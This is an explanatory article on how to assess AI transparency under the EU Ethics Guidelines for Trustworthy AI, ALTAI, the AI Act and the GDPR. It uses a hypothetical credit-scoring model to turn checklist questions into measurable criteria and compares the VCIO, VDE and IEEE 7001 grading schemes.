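# Transparency metrics for AI systems: what the EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI ask for and how to measure it

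## What the EU guidelines ask of a transparent AI system

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are voluntary recommendations for organisations that develop, buy or use artificial intelligence. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society, wrote them for the European Commission and presented them on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements, of which transparency is the fourth. The other six concern human agency and oversight, safety and technical robustness, privacy and data handling, fairness and non-discrimination, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

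The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI divide transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means being able to establish which data, model version and steps produced a given output. Explainability means being able to explain to the people concerned, in terms they can understand, how a system works and why it produced an output. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do.

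Transparency metrics are the observations and numbers an assessor uses to judge whether a system meets this requirement. The expert group supplied no metrics, only questions, first in a pilot list in the third chapter of the Guidelines and then in a revised list in July 2020. It left each organisation to decide what counts as a good answer.

### Trained models, black boxes and explanations

Programmers of conventional software write the rules themselves, such as refusing a loan to anyone below a certain income. Developers of a trained model start with a general mathematical formula that contains many adjustable numbers. They feed it past cases with known outcomes, and a computer adjusts the numbers step by step until the formula's outputs fit those outcomes well. The formula can then make predictions from new inputs. A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, can contain billions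 of these numbers. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) traces the demand for explanations to the fact that such a model's rules emerge from the data without anyone programming them.

In a hypothetical case, a software company trains a model on records of which past consumer loans were repaid, and sells it to a bank. The model receives about thirty facts about each new applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and returns a score, which is the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay. A loan officer sees the score and nearly always follows it. The bank refuses one applicant, who asks why.

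Even if the company printed out every number in the model, the applicant would not understand the decision, because no single number stands for a reason. A missed payment may weigh heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another, depending on the other facts in the file. Such a model is called a black box. Cynthia Rudin points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the term covers both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that its owner keeps secret. The bank may well face both problems. An assessor should distinguish between them, because a contract or a regulator's order can give access to a secret model but can't make a complicated one easier to understand.

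"Explanation" also has more than one meaning. Rudin writes that in its most common technical use, it refers to a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour, and it concerns how the model works rather than how the world works. "Your missed payments raised your score" can be true of the formula even if missed payments don't predict who will repay. Researchers also distinguish a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour in general, from a local one, which accounts for a single output and is what the refused applicant wants.

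The British data protection regulator, the ICO, says in its guidance *What goes into an explanation?* that the main reason to give an explanation is to justify a particular result to the person affected. The ICO separates explanations of the outcome (why this applicant got this score) from explanations of the process (how the organisation designed and ran the system). It adds that staff who use a system and auditors who check it also need explanations. A loan officer, for instance, needs to know when to distrust a score. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* identifies seven kinds of costs in providing explanations and argues that an explanation is socially useful only when its total benefits exceed its costs.

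### From explicability to transparency

The group first published a draft for comment, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which stated that the Guidelines are neither an official Commission document nor legally binding. The group received more than 500 comments before publishing the final version, according to the European Commission's accompanying web page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final text remained voluntary, though the EU's AI Act, a later and binding law, refers to it.

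The Guidelines move from fundamental rights to ethical principles, then to requirements, and finally to assessment questions, becoming more concrete at each step. The final version has four principles and seven requirements, down from five and ten in the draft. It keeps explicability as a principle, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. Under this principle, organisations should keep their processes transparent, be open about what their systems can do and what they are for, and explain decisions, as far as possible, to the people directly or indirectly affected. The experts' reason is that without such information a person cannot properly contest a decision. An assessor can therefore test an explanation by asking whether a refused applicant could use it to challenge the decision.

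Transparency is the requirement that puts explicability into practice, and it extends to the data, the system and the business model.

For traceability, the experts want organisations to document the data sets and processes behind a decision "to the best possible standard", including how the data was gathered and labelled and which algorithms were used. They want the decisions themselves documented too. The aim is to find out why a decision was wrong and prevent similar mistakes. If the bank discovers that it refused someone because of another person's debts, it should be able to find the input record and the version of the model that scored it.

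Explainability has a technical side and a human side. On the technical side, people should be able to understand and trace the system's decisions, although the experts accept that this may reduce accuracy. People whose lives are significantly affected by a system should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to the expertise of whoever receives it, such as a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. For the loan model, an applicant needs the few facts that decided the case, a regulator needs evidence about thousands of cases, and a researcher may want the training method. On the human side, the organisation should be able to explain how far the system shapes its decisions, why it designed the system as it did and why it uses it at all. The bank should therefore explain that the loan officer nearly always follows the score.

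Under the guidelines' provisions on communication, an AI system should not present itself as human, and people have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system. Where needed to protect fundamental rights, they should also be able to deal with a person instead. Organisations should tell practitioners or end-users about the system's capabilities and limitations in a way that suits the use, which may include stating its level of accuracy.

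Sometimes nobody can establish why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI call these cases black boxes. As a fallback, they propose traceability, auditability (outsiders or internal auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design processes) and open communication about the system's capabilities. This fallback applies only if the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The need for an explanation depends on the context and on how much harm a wrong output would do.

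This safeguard adds hardly any requirements for black-box systems beyond those for other systems, unless the assessor deliberately sets a higher standard. Traceability and communication already apply to every system under the transparency requirement, and auditability falls under accountability, another of the seven requirements. The guidelines also leave open who decides that an explanation is impossible, and on what evidence. In the loan case, the software company has a commercial interest in that decision.

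### The pilot list and ALTAI compared

The Commission invited organisations to try out the pilot list from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), and the process included fifty in-depth interviews. The expert group then published its revision, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, on 17 July 2020. The table shows shortened versions of the two lists' transparency questions side by side. Its last column adds the evidence needed to answer them honestly, which neither list specifies.

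| Subject | Pilot list (2019) | ALTAI (2020) | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and testing | Did you document how you programmed or trained the system, and how you tested it? | Do you have measures for traceability over the whole lifecycle? | Document |
| Individual decisions | Did you document the outcomes, and the decisions that different cases would produce? | Can you trace which data, and which model or rules, led to a decision? Do you log decisions? | Log; for different cases, a test of the model |
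| Quality of inputs and outputs | No question under transparency | Do you continuously assess both? | Log |
| Intelligibility | How far can people understand the system's decisions? | No question | Test of the model; test with people |
| Reasons for a decision | Did you ensure an explanation that all users can understand? | Did you explain the decisions to the users? | Document; for understanding, a test with people |
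| Choice of model | Did you try to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible? Can you examine the model after training? | No question | Test of the model |
| Role in the organisation | How far does the system influence decisions? Why did you deploy it here? What is its business model? | No question | Document; for influence, a log |
| Response of users | Do you take in users' feedback and adapt the system? | Do you continuously survey users on whether they understand the decisions? | Document; test with people |
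| Presence of AI | Did you tell users that they are interacting with an AI system, and label it? | Do you tell users of interactive systems that they are not dealing with a human? | Document; test with people |
| Purpose and criteria | Did you inform users of the reasons and criteria behind outcomes, and of who benefits? | Can users learn the purpose, criteria and limitations of decisions, and the benefits? | Document |
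| Limits and risks | Did you communicate limitations and risks, such as bias, to deployers and end-users? | Did you communicate limitations and risks, such as error rates, to users? | Document; for error rates, a test of the model |
| Proper use | Did you specify usage scenarios, and consider confusion, confirmation bias and fatigue? | Did you provide training material and disclaimers? | Document; test with people |

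The revised list, ALTAI, covers traceability better than the pilot list. The pilot list was mostly about documenting methods, which a company can do without being able to reconstruct a single decision. The ALTAI questions are about whether it can reconstruct one. For example, an assessor can pick a refusal from last March and check whether the bank can produce the input data and the model version.

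Explainability, by contrast, was cut to two questions: whether the organisation explained the decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys users on their understanding. The questions about the model itself were removed, including the one about the simplest interpretable model. That question was important because it called for evidence about whether a black box was necessary. The software company could have answered it by training a short points-based scorecard on the same loans and comparing it with the company's own model. An organisation that works through the transparency part of ALTAI can now invoke the black-box fallback without having tried a simpler model.

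The expert group did not give reasons for individual deletions. On the website of the online version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group says it responded to the pilot feedback by shortening the list, reducing overlap, clearly separating legal obligations from recommendations, and using fewer adjectives open to interpretation. "Simplest" and "most interpretable" are such adjectives, which may be why the question was deleted. The group could also have dealt with the problem by defining them.

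Some of the revised list's questions about transparency are outside its transparency section. The questions on human agency include whether end-users and other people are aware that a decision comes from an algorithm. The questions on accuracy include whether people know what level of accuracy to expect, and the questions on accountability include whether independent third parties can audit the system.

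The two surviving explainability questions have a further weakness in that both concern only "users". The ALTAI glossary defines a user as someone who uses, supports or maintains the product, such as a system administrator or database administrator. It calls a person affected by the system a "subject", such as someone whose benefits depend on its output. In the loan case, the officer is a user and the applicant is a subject. The bank could brief its loan officers, survey them every quarter and truthfully answer yes to both questions while telling applicants nothing. That would defeat the purpose stated in the introduction to the questions, which is for explanations to reach the people affected so that they can contest decisions. A careful assessor will ask both questions separately for users and subjects.

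### Evidence without a pass mark

If the questions in the table are read literally, documents would settle more of them than any other kind of evidence. Documents are also the easiest evidence to produce. A screenshot proves that the bank displayed a notice about automated scoring, but not that any applicant noticed it. Similarly, a training manual doesn't prove that anyone used it. Logs are harder to fabricate afterwards, provided that the assessor chooses which decisions to look up.

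Tests with people appear explicitly only in the survey question, which is worded so loosely that an organisation can satisfy it by asking users whether they feel they understand. Comprehension is what a person can correctly infer or do after receiving an explanation, which can differ from how well they feel they understand it. For example, a loan officer may report complete understanding and still misjudge which change in an applicant's file would affect the score.

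Tests of the model are even rarer. The pilot list touched on them in its questions about different cases and about examining the model after training. ALTAI's transparency questions require such a test only indirectly, because an organisation has to know its error rates before it can report them. Neither list has a question about faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually did. The bank could send every refused applicant a clear letter that gives the wrong reasons and still answer each explainability question in ALTAI satisfactorily.

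None of the questions in either list comes with a metric or a threshold for a good enough answer. Two ALTAI footnotes on traceability come closest, suggesting automated checks such as counting missing values in the input data and testing whether prediction scores fall within expected ranges. These checks are usable indicators, but the footnotes give no limit for the number of missing values. ALTAI asks whether the organisation used metrics to test its definition of fairness and whether it defined risk metrics and risk levels for safety, but it has no comparable question about transparency.

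*E-LENS* (2025), a paper on checking AI systems against ethical principles, lists the lack of quantitative evaluation of explainability among ALTAI's weaknesses. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that researchers working on weather and climate models have called for standardised metrics.

When an organisation completes the online version of ALTAI, the tool charts its adherence to the seven requirements and adds recommendations. A team at University College Cork, led by the expert group's vice-chair Barry O'Sullivan, built the tool as a prototype. The chart reflects the organisation's own ratings, and *How to complete ALTAI* presents it solely as a help in finding areas to improve. Such ratings can vary widely between raters. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, by Tokas,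 Omerovic and Halvorsrud, reports four assessments of one product recommender, with transparency scores from zero to about 4.

The lack of thresholds in the Guidelines is defensible because they cover AI in general. The draft contrasts systems that recommend songs with systems that recommend critical medical treatment, and a single pass mark would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. ALTAI is accordingly meant for flexible use, and organisations may leave out elements or add their own. This justifies only the lack of a universal threshold, so the bank still needs a threshold for its loan model. A threshold chosen after the bank has seen its results is worth very little.

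The experts did not offer either list as proof of compliance. The pilot list warns that "compliance with this assessment list is not evidence of legal compliance". In the ALTAI disclaimer, the experts also "do not offer any guarantee as to the compliance of an AI system" with the seven requirements themselves. A bank that answers yes to every question therefore has no assurance from them that its loan model is transparent, even in the Guidelines' own sense.

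## Deciding what must be shown, and to whom

Before collecting any evidence, an assessor should write down which system is being assessed, what the organisation uses it for, who needs information about it, and what each of them must be able to do with that information. Whether evidence is useful depends on what it is needed for. For example, a chart of the model's most influential inputs may help a developer find an error, but it doesn't help a refused applicant challenge the decision.

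### The system, its version and its use

The model in the hypothetical loan case consists of 400 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, such as whether income exceeds €30,000 and, if so, whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. Each path through the questions ends in a small positive or negative number. The software adds the 400 numbers to a fixed starting value and converts the sum, s, into a probability of default: p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A single tree is easy to read, but missed payments may come up in 150 of the trees, each time in combination with other facts, so reading the trees one by one doesn't reveal how much a missed payment added to the score.

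The bank uses version 3.2 of the model for personal loans of up to €20,000. The software recommends refusal when the score is above 10 per cent. A loan officer reviews every recommendation and may override it, but last year officers did so in 2 of every 100 cases. The refused applicant's sum is −1.8, which gives a score of 14 per cent. The sum would have to fall to about −2.2 to reach the cutoff.

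The assessor should examine the whole system, not only the trees. Other components fetch the applicant's data from a credit bureau, apply the cutoff, display the result to the officer and write the reasons in the refusal letter. The bank sets the cutoff outside the trees, so even a perfect account of how the trees produced 14 per cent would not explain why that figure led to a refusal.

Each component can also change separately. The company may retrain the model, the bank may lower the cutoff, or an update to the explanation software may produce different reasons for the same score. The assessor's findings therefore hold only for a particular combination of versions and a particular use. For example, a model's accuracy on small personal loans is poor evidence of its accuracy on mortgages.

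### What each audience must be able to do

| Audience | Purpose | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's technical staff | Operate the system | Intended use, required input data, expected accuracy, circumstances that reduce it, planned updates |
| Loan officer | Oversee the system by following or overriding its scores | Meaning of the score and cutoff, main factors in the case at hand, kinds of applicant for whom scores are unreliable |
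| Person about to apply | Decide whether to apply | That a model will score the application, what kinds of data it uses, possible consequences |
| Refused applicant | Contest the refusal or improve a later application | Personal data used, role of the score, reasons for the result, changes that would have led to a different result |
| Complaints investigator | Find out what happened in one case | Input record, score, version of each component, officer's action |
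| Auditor or regulator | Audit the system across many cases | Documentation, logs, access to the model for testing |

People about to apply and people already refused need different information, so the table separates them. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI*, derive this distinction from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. Before a decision, people need a description of the model, its data and the possible consequences. Afterwards, they need the justification for the decision, the steps that led to it, the data used and the circumstances of the processing.

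Sovrano and colleagues also argue that no fixed explanation can serve everyone, because a short one omits facts that some readers need and a complete one may bury those facts in hundreds of pages. They propose an interactive tool that lets readers assemble their own explanation. Whatever form the explanations take, the assessor should judge each row of the table separately, because clear information for loan officers doesn't make up for an unintelligible letter to applicants.

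The audiences also differ in whether they can rely on the bank's goodwill. Developers and technical staff generally both want a model that works, but a refused applicant who suspects discrimination has interests opposed to the bank's. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out that the bank then has no incentive to reveal a reason the applicant could contest. Explanation methods leave many choices open, so the bank can choose an explanation that suits it without anyone noticing. They consider it better to test the model's decisions directly, which is why an auditor needs access to the model as well as the bank's explanations.

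### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act makes part of this information compulsory for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring that can deny people a loan as one example. In the loan case, the software company is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in its business.

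In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The dates below apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who owes it | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11: technical documentation | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
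| Article 12: automatic logging of events | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13: interpretable output and instructions for use | Provider, to the deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14: design for human oversight | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11): notice that a high-risk system makes or assists a decision | Deployer, to the person concerned | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 50: notice of interaction with AI, and marking of AI-generated content | Provider or deployer, depending on the case | 2 August 2026 |
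| Article 86: explanation of an individual decision | Deployer, to the person affected | 2 August 2026, subject to a transitional rule |

The dates differ because the Omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the first five duties in the table. Articles 50 and 86 are in other chapters and keep the Act's general date of application. Providers of content generators on the market before 2 August 2026 received four more months to mark their output. Article 50 would concern the bank mainly if the bank added something like a chatbot, because applicants don't interact with the scoring model.

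### Article 13: information for the deployer

Article 13(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The type and degree of transparency must allow the provider and the deployer to fulfil their duties under Section 3 of the same chapter. Article 13(2) requires instructions for use, in digital or another suitable form, that are concise, complete, correct and clear, as well as relevant, accessible and understandable to deployers.

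The third paragraph sets the minimum contents. The table below paraphrases every point in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page and adds an example from the loan case.

| Point | Required content | Loan case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Identity and contact details of the provider and any authorised representative | The software company's address |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Scoring personal loans of up to €20,000 |
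| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, including metrics, robustness and cybersecurity, and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them | Actual default rate among applicants scored at 14 per cent, and the likely effect of a recession |
| (b)(iii) | Foreseeable circumstances, in proper use or misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Use of the score to screen tenants |
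| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output | A feature that lists the main reasons for a score |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for particular people or groups | Error rate for applicants under 25 |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, specifications for input data, or other relevant information about training, validation and test data | Age and origin of the loan records |
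| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret and properly use the output | Meaning of a score of 14 per cent |
| (c) | Any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had already planned at the initial conformity assessment, the check of compliance before sale or use | Yearly retraining |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpreting outputs | Override function and display of reasons |
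| (e) | Computing and hardware needs, expected lifetime, and the type and frequency of maintenance, including software updates | Quarterly updates |
| (f) | Where relevant, mechanisms for collecting, storing and interpreting logs | Export of one decision's record |

All of this information goes to the bank. Article 13 gives the applicant no right to see any of it.

### Article 86: an explanation for the person affected

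The first paragraph of Article 86, as given on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, entitles the applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

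The second paragraph of Article 86 allows exceptions under EU law, or under national law that complies with it. The third makes the article apply only to the extent that EU law doesn't provide the same right elsewhere.

To satisfy Article 86, the bank would therefore have to describe both the trees and what the loan officer did. It would also have to disclose the 10 per cent cutoff if that was a main element of the decision.

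Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a person refused a loan today may be unable to rely on it. Under the Omnibus's transitional rule, the Act generally applies to operators (including deployers such as the bank) of high-risk systems on the market or in service before the Chapter III date only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date. For Annex III systems, that date is 2 December 2027. Read literally, the rule exempts the bank from Article 86 for as long as the model's design stays essentially the same. The rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk are also in the postponed part of the Act.

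A court might read the exemption more narrowly. The Omnibus's recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, describe the exemption mainly as extra time for providers, whereas Article 86 gives a right to individuals. The assessor should record this uncertainty rather than enter only "2 August 2026" or "2 December 2027" in a checklist.

The transitional rule is another reason to record versions carefully. According to the recitals, the date that matters is when the provider first placed any unit of that type and model on the EU market, or when any such unit first went into service there. The software company's first sale to another bank could therefore set the date. The assessor should also record each retraining, since someone may later have to decide whether it was a significant design change.

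### The data-protection right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR already gives refused applicants a right to information about automated decisions, regardless of when the AI Act applies. They are entitled to know that such a decision exists and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the decision's significance and expected consequences. This includes decisions based on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The right applies at least to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects.

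The loan officer's involvement could take the bank's decisions outside this definition. But in *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. That case concerned an outside scoring agency, whereas the bank runs the model itself. The assessor should therefore check whether the officers' review really influences decisions. An override rate of 2 per cent suggests that it has little influence, although the officers may have examined the files carefully and agreed with the scores. The assessor could also check how long they spent on each file and whether they consulted anything besides the score.

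In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU explained what the bank would have to disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her uncreditworthy. An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information, and the court enforcing that ruling asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

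An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed giving her the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule from the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitled the customer to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Article 22(3) lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would therefore be enough. The company must explain the processing even if it is complex. The Austrian court could, however, find it sufficient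 to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result.

A clear letter that misstates how the model reached its result would fail because of the words "actually applied", so the assessor has to compare the bank's explanations with the model. The judgment also casts doubt on part of the list by Sovrano and colleagues. The complete chain of steps may help an expert acting for the applicant, but it would not be a sufficient explanation for the applicant.

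People who are told which changes would have led to a different result need to know when that advice holds as much as they need the advice itself. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and advised by the bank to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, and assumes that being older won't matter and that a balance above $14,000 would be just as good. Either assumption can be false for a complex model, including one built from many decision trees. The paper proposes that whoever provides an explanation also state the conditions under which the advice remains valid and which other changes could invalidate it.

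Dun & Bradstreet also argued that trade secrets protected it from further disclosure. The CJEU held that a company must give the required information to the supervisory authority or court if it considers the information a trade secret or finds that it contains other people's protected data. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret. In the loan case, the bank should make sure its contract with the software company allows disclosure to an authority or court.

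Article 86 of the AI Act does not require a decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose application a loan officer had genuinely reviewed. However, an opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR right.

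### Does Article 13 require explainability?

Researchers disagree about whether Article 13 obliges providers to build systems that can explain individual outputs, or whether good instructions are enough. Most of their arguments concern the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the main duty in the article's first paragraph has changed little since.

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) argues, contrary to Bordt and colleagues, that the first paragraph is an explainability requirement. It cites the duty to describe the system's characteristics and limitations, and a recital about systems too complex for people to understand. It also relies on Article 14, which requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly. That article mentions "interpretation tools and methods", which the paper takes as a reference to explanation techniques.

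Bordt and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same recital, which calls for transparency only to a "certain degree" and refers to documentation and instructions as the means to achieve it. In their view, a provider must make the system's general functioning interpretable but arguably doesn't have to supply explanations in the computer-science sense. They add that a duty to make all processing traceable would exclude black-box models from high-risk uses, including medical ones, and might hinder innovation.

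*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) interprets the transparency duty by its stated aim of helping providers and users comply with their other obligations. On this reading, transparency is sufficient if it lets the provider, and where necessary the authorities, evaluate whether the system conforms to the law. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) finds that the proposal directly requires only global explanations, given through documentation and instructions. But a person overseeing the system will generally need a local explanation to understand a particular output, so Article 14 may require one indirectly.

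*Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) concludes that amendments to the AI Act weakened explainability in favour of traceability and oversight, and that Article 13 shifted towards instructions for use. But the legislators also added points (b)(iv) and (b)(vii), on explaining and interpreting output, which were not in the proposal. An engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, treats explanation techniques as a direct way of meeting both points. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) states that the Act does not explicitly refer to explainability, which is hard to reconcile with point (b)(iv) and the right to explanation in Article 86. The paper is still right that the Act sets no tangible threshold for transparency.

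Point (b)(iv) does not settle the dispute. It applies only "where applicable", so a company whose system has no explanation feature could answer that it has nothing to describe. The first paragraph provides the stronger argument for explainability, because it concerns the system's design as well as its instructions. If trained officers who have read the instructions still can't interpret a score, better instructions may not be enough. But "interpret" is ambiguous. An officer may understand that about 14 in 100 applicants with this score default and still not know why this applicant received it. That understanding could be enough to use the score as a statistic, but not to notice that it is based on another person's debts.

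For the loan model, the assessor should therefore require local explanations. Officers need them to detect such errors, and the bank needs them to answer applicants under the GDPR. The software company might still satisfy Article 13 without providing them, because that article ties the required degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of Chapter III, and the bank's duty to explain decisions under Article 86 is in a different chapter. A bank that buys such a model should make local explanations a condition of the contract.

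## Turning a guideline question into a criterion that can be checked

One of ALTAI's two explainability questions is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The bank could answer yes because it sends refusal letters, because its loan officers attended a briefing, or because its website has a page about credit scoring. Another assessor could answer no based on the same facts. To get an answer that doesn't depend on who gives it, the assessor has to replace the question with statements that can be checked against evidence.

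The VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators, observables) breaks this work into stages. The interdisciplinary AI Ethics Impact Group set it out in a report from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020). A value is a general concern, such as transparency. A criterion defines what would fulfil or violate the value. An assessor usually cannot observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they look for a sign of it, called the indicator. The observable is what the assessor finds and records. VCIO has no separate stage for setting a threshold, so the assessor has to add one.

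### One question, three criteria

The value behind the ALTAI question is explainability. The assessor turns the question into a criterion that can be checked, first for refused applicants, who may want to contest the decision, and then for loan officers.

A first criterion might be "The bank gives refused applicants a clear explanation", but assessors can disagree about "clear", and a clear letter with the wrong reasons would pass. "Every refused applicant receives the true reasons in a form that helps them contest the refusal" is better, but it makes three claims. The bank could satisfy one while failing the others, so the table separates them.

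| Stage | Delivery | Faithfulness | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Every refused applicant receives reasons specific to the case, together with the refusal | The reasons in the letter are the facts that most raised the applicant's score | A reader of the letter can tell which fact to contest |
| Indicator | Share of refusals with such a letter | Share of letters that agree with a test of the model | Share of readers who find a planted error |
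| Observable | 200 refusals drawn at random from the log and matched with the archived letters | 100 letters, each compared with how version 3.2 responds when the assessor changes the facts | Answers from 60 people outside banking, each with a letter and a file about an invented applicant |
| Threshold | No letter missing | At least 95 letters agree | At least 48 people find the error |

The thresholds are choices, but the assessor can give reasons for them. If 1.5 per cent of all refusals lacked a proper letter, a random sample of 200 would contain none of them only about 5 per cent of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding none in the sample is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 1.5 per cent. Finding none in a sample of 50 would be equally good evidence only that the rate is below about 6 per cent. The comprehension threshold allows for one reader in five being unable to find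 the error. If the bank refuses 5,000 people a year, that could leave 1,000 applicants with a letter they can't use, and the bank should have to defend that number.

None of these rows follows logically from the row above it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung report illustrates this with the example of a lake. Everyone may agree on water quality as a value, but people who drink from the lake want a low phosphate level, while people who fish in it want more phosphate because it feeds the fish.

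The loan letter involves a similar choice. It can give the facts that most raised the score, which help an applicant contest the refusal, or the facts that are easiest to change, which help with the next application. The criterion in the table serves the first purpose. An assessor who prefers the second would write a different criterion and might fail the same letter, so the written assessment should give the reason for the choice.

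### Ready-made grades

VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, has turned VCIO into a grading scheme called VDE SPEC 90012. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote the specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, with a project group that included people from BASF, Siemens, SAP and the testing company TÜV Süd. Each indicator has descriptions for grades from A (best) to G (worst), a scale that VDE (2022) modelled on the energy labels of household appliances.

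Transparency has four criteria in this scheme: documentation of data sets, documentation of how the system operates, intelligibility, and access for people outside the company. The intelligibility criterion fills two gaps in ALTAI. It includes an indicator for whether the developers chose the most intelligible model that could do the job, which is close to the question the expert group deleted. It also grades explanations for users and for affected persons separately.

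For affected persons, the company earns an A if it based its explanations on their feedback, for example by testing the explanations with them or drawing on experience with earlier products. It gets an intermediate grade if the explanations reflect feedback from only some groups, if it designed them without any participation, or if they suit only one group. The company gets a G if it didn't adapt the explanations to affected persons at all.

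These grades describe how the bank designed the letter but don't measure whether anyone understands it. The bank could test a draft with applicants, see most of them fail, rewrite the letter without testing it again, and still claim an A. A competitor whose applicants all understand its letter would get a lower grade if it had consulted nobody. The 2020 report had a separate indicator for whether explanations are intelligible to their audience, but its best grade also required only that somebody had run a test, regardless of the result. The intelligibility indicators in VDE SPEC 90012 also don't cover faithfulness. An assessor who uses the scheme would have to add the last two columns of the table above.

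Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grade because they describe a product independently of the risk it poses. They leave minimum levels to companies, users and public authorities. For example, the bank's contract could require the software company to reach at least a B for explanations to affected persons.

VDE still lists the specification among its criteria for trustworthy AI, alongside a newer quality standard from the MISSION KI project, which VDE (2025) developed with PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab and others. The newer standard is for low-risk systems, so it doesn't fit a credit-scoring model.

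### Two other designs

The engineering association IEEE took a different approach in its standard IEEE 7001-2021. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which is meant to cover any autonomous system, including software that recommends loans. The draft defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The published standard keeps five levels for each group, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

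Each level in the draft names a property, and the assessor determines only whether it is demonstrably present. The abbreviated version for users of robots runs as follows:

| Level | Requirement for users |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances |
| 2 | The same information as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" |
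| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" |
| 5 | Not defined |

For accident investigators, the levels build on one another, from a recording of the situation around the robot to a log that includes the reasons for its main decisions, with tools to visualise the log. In the loan case, a level 3 system would tell the officer why the applicant scored 14 per cent, and a level 4 system would show what the score would be without the missed payment.

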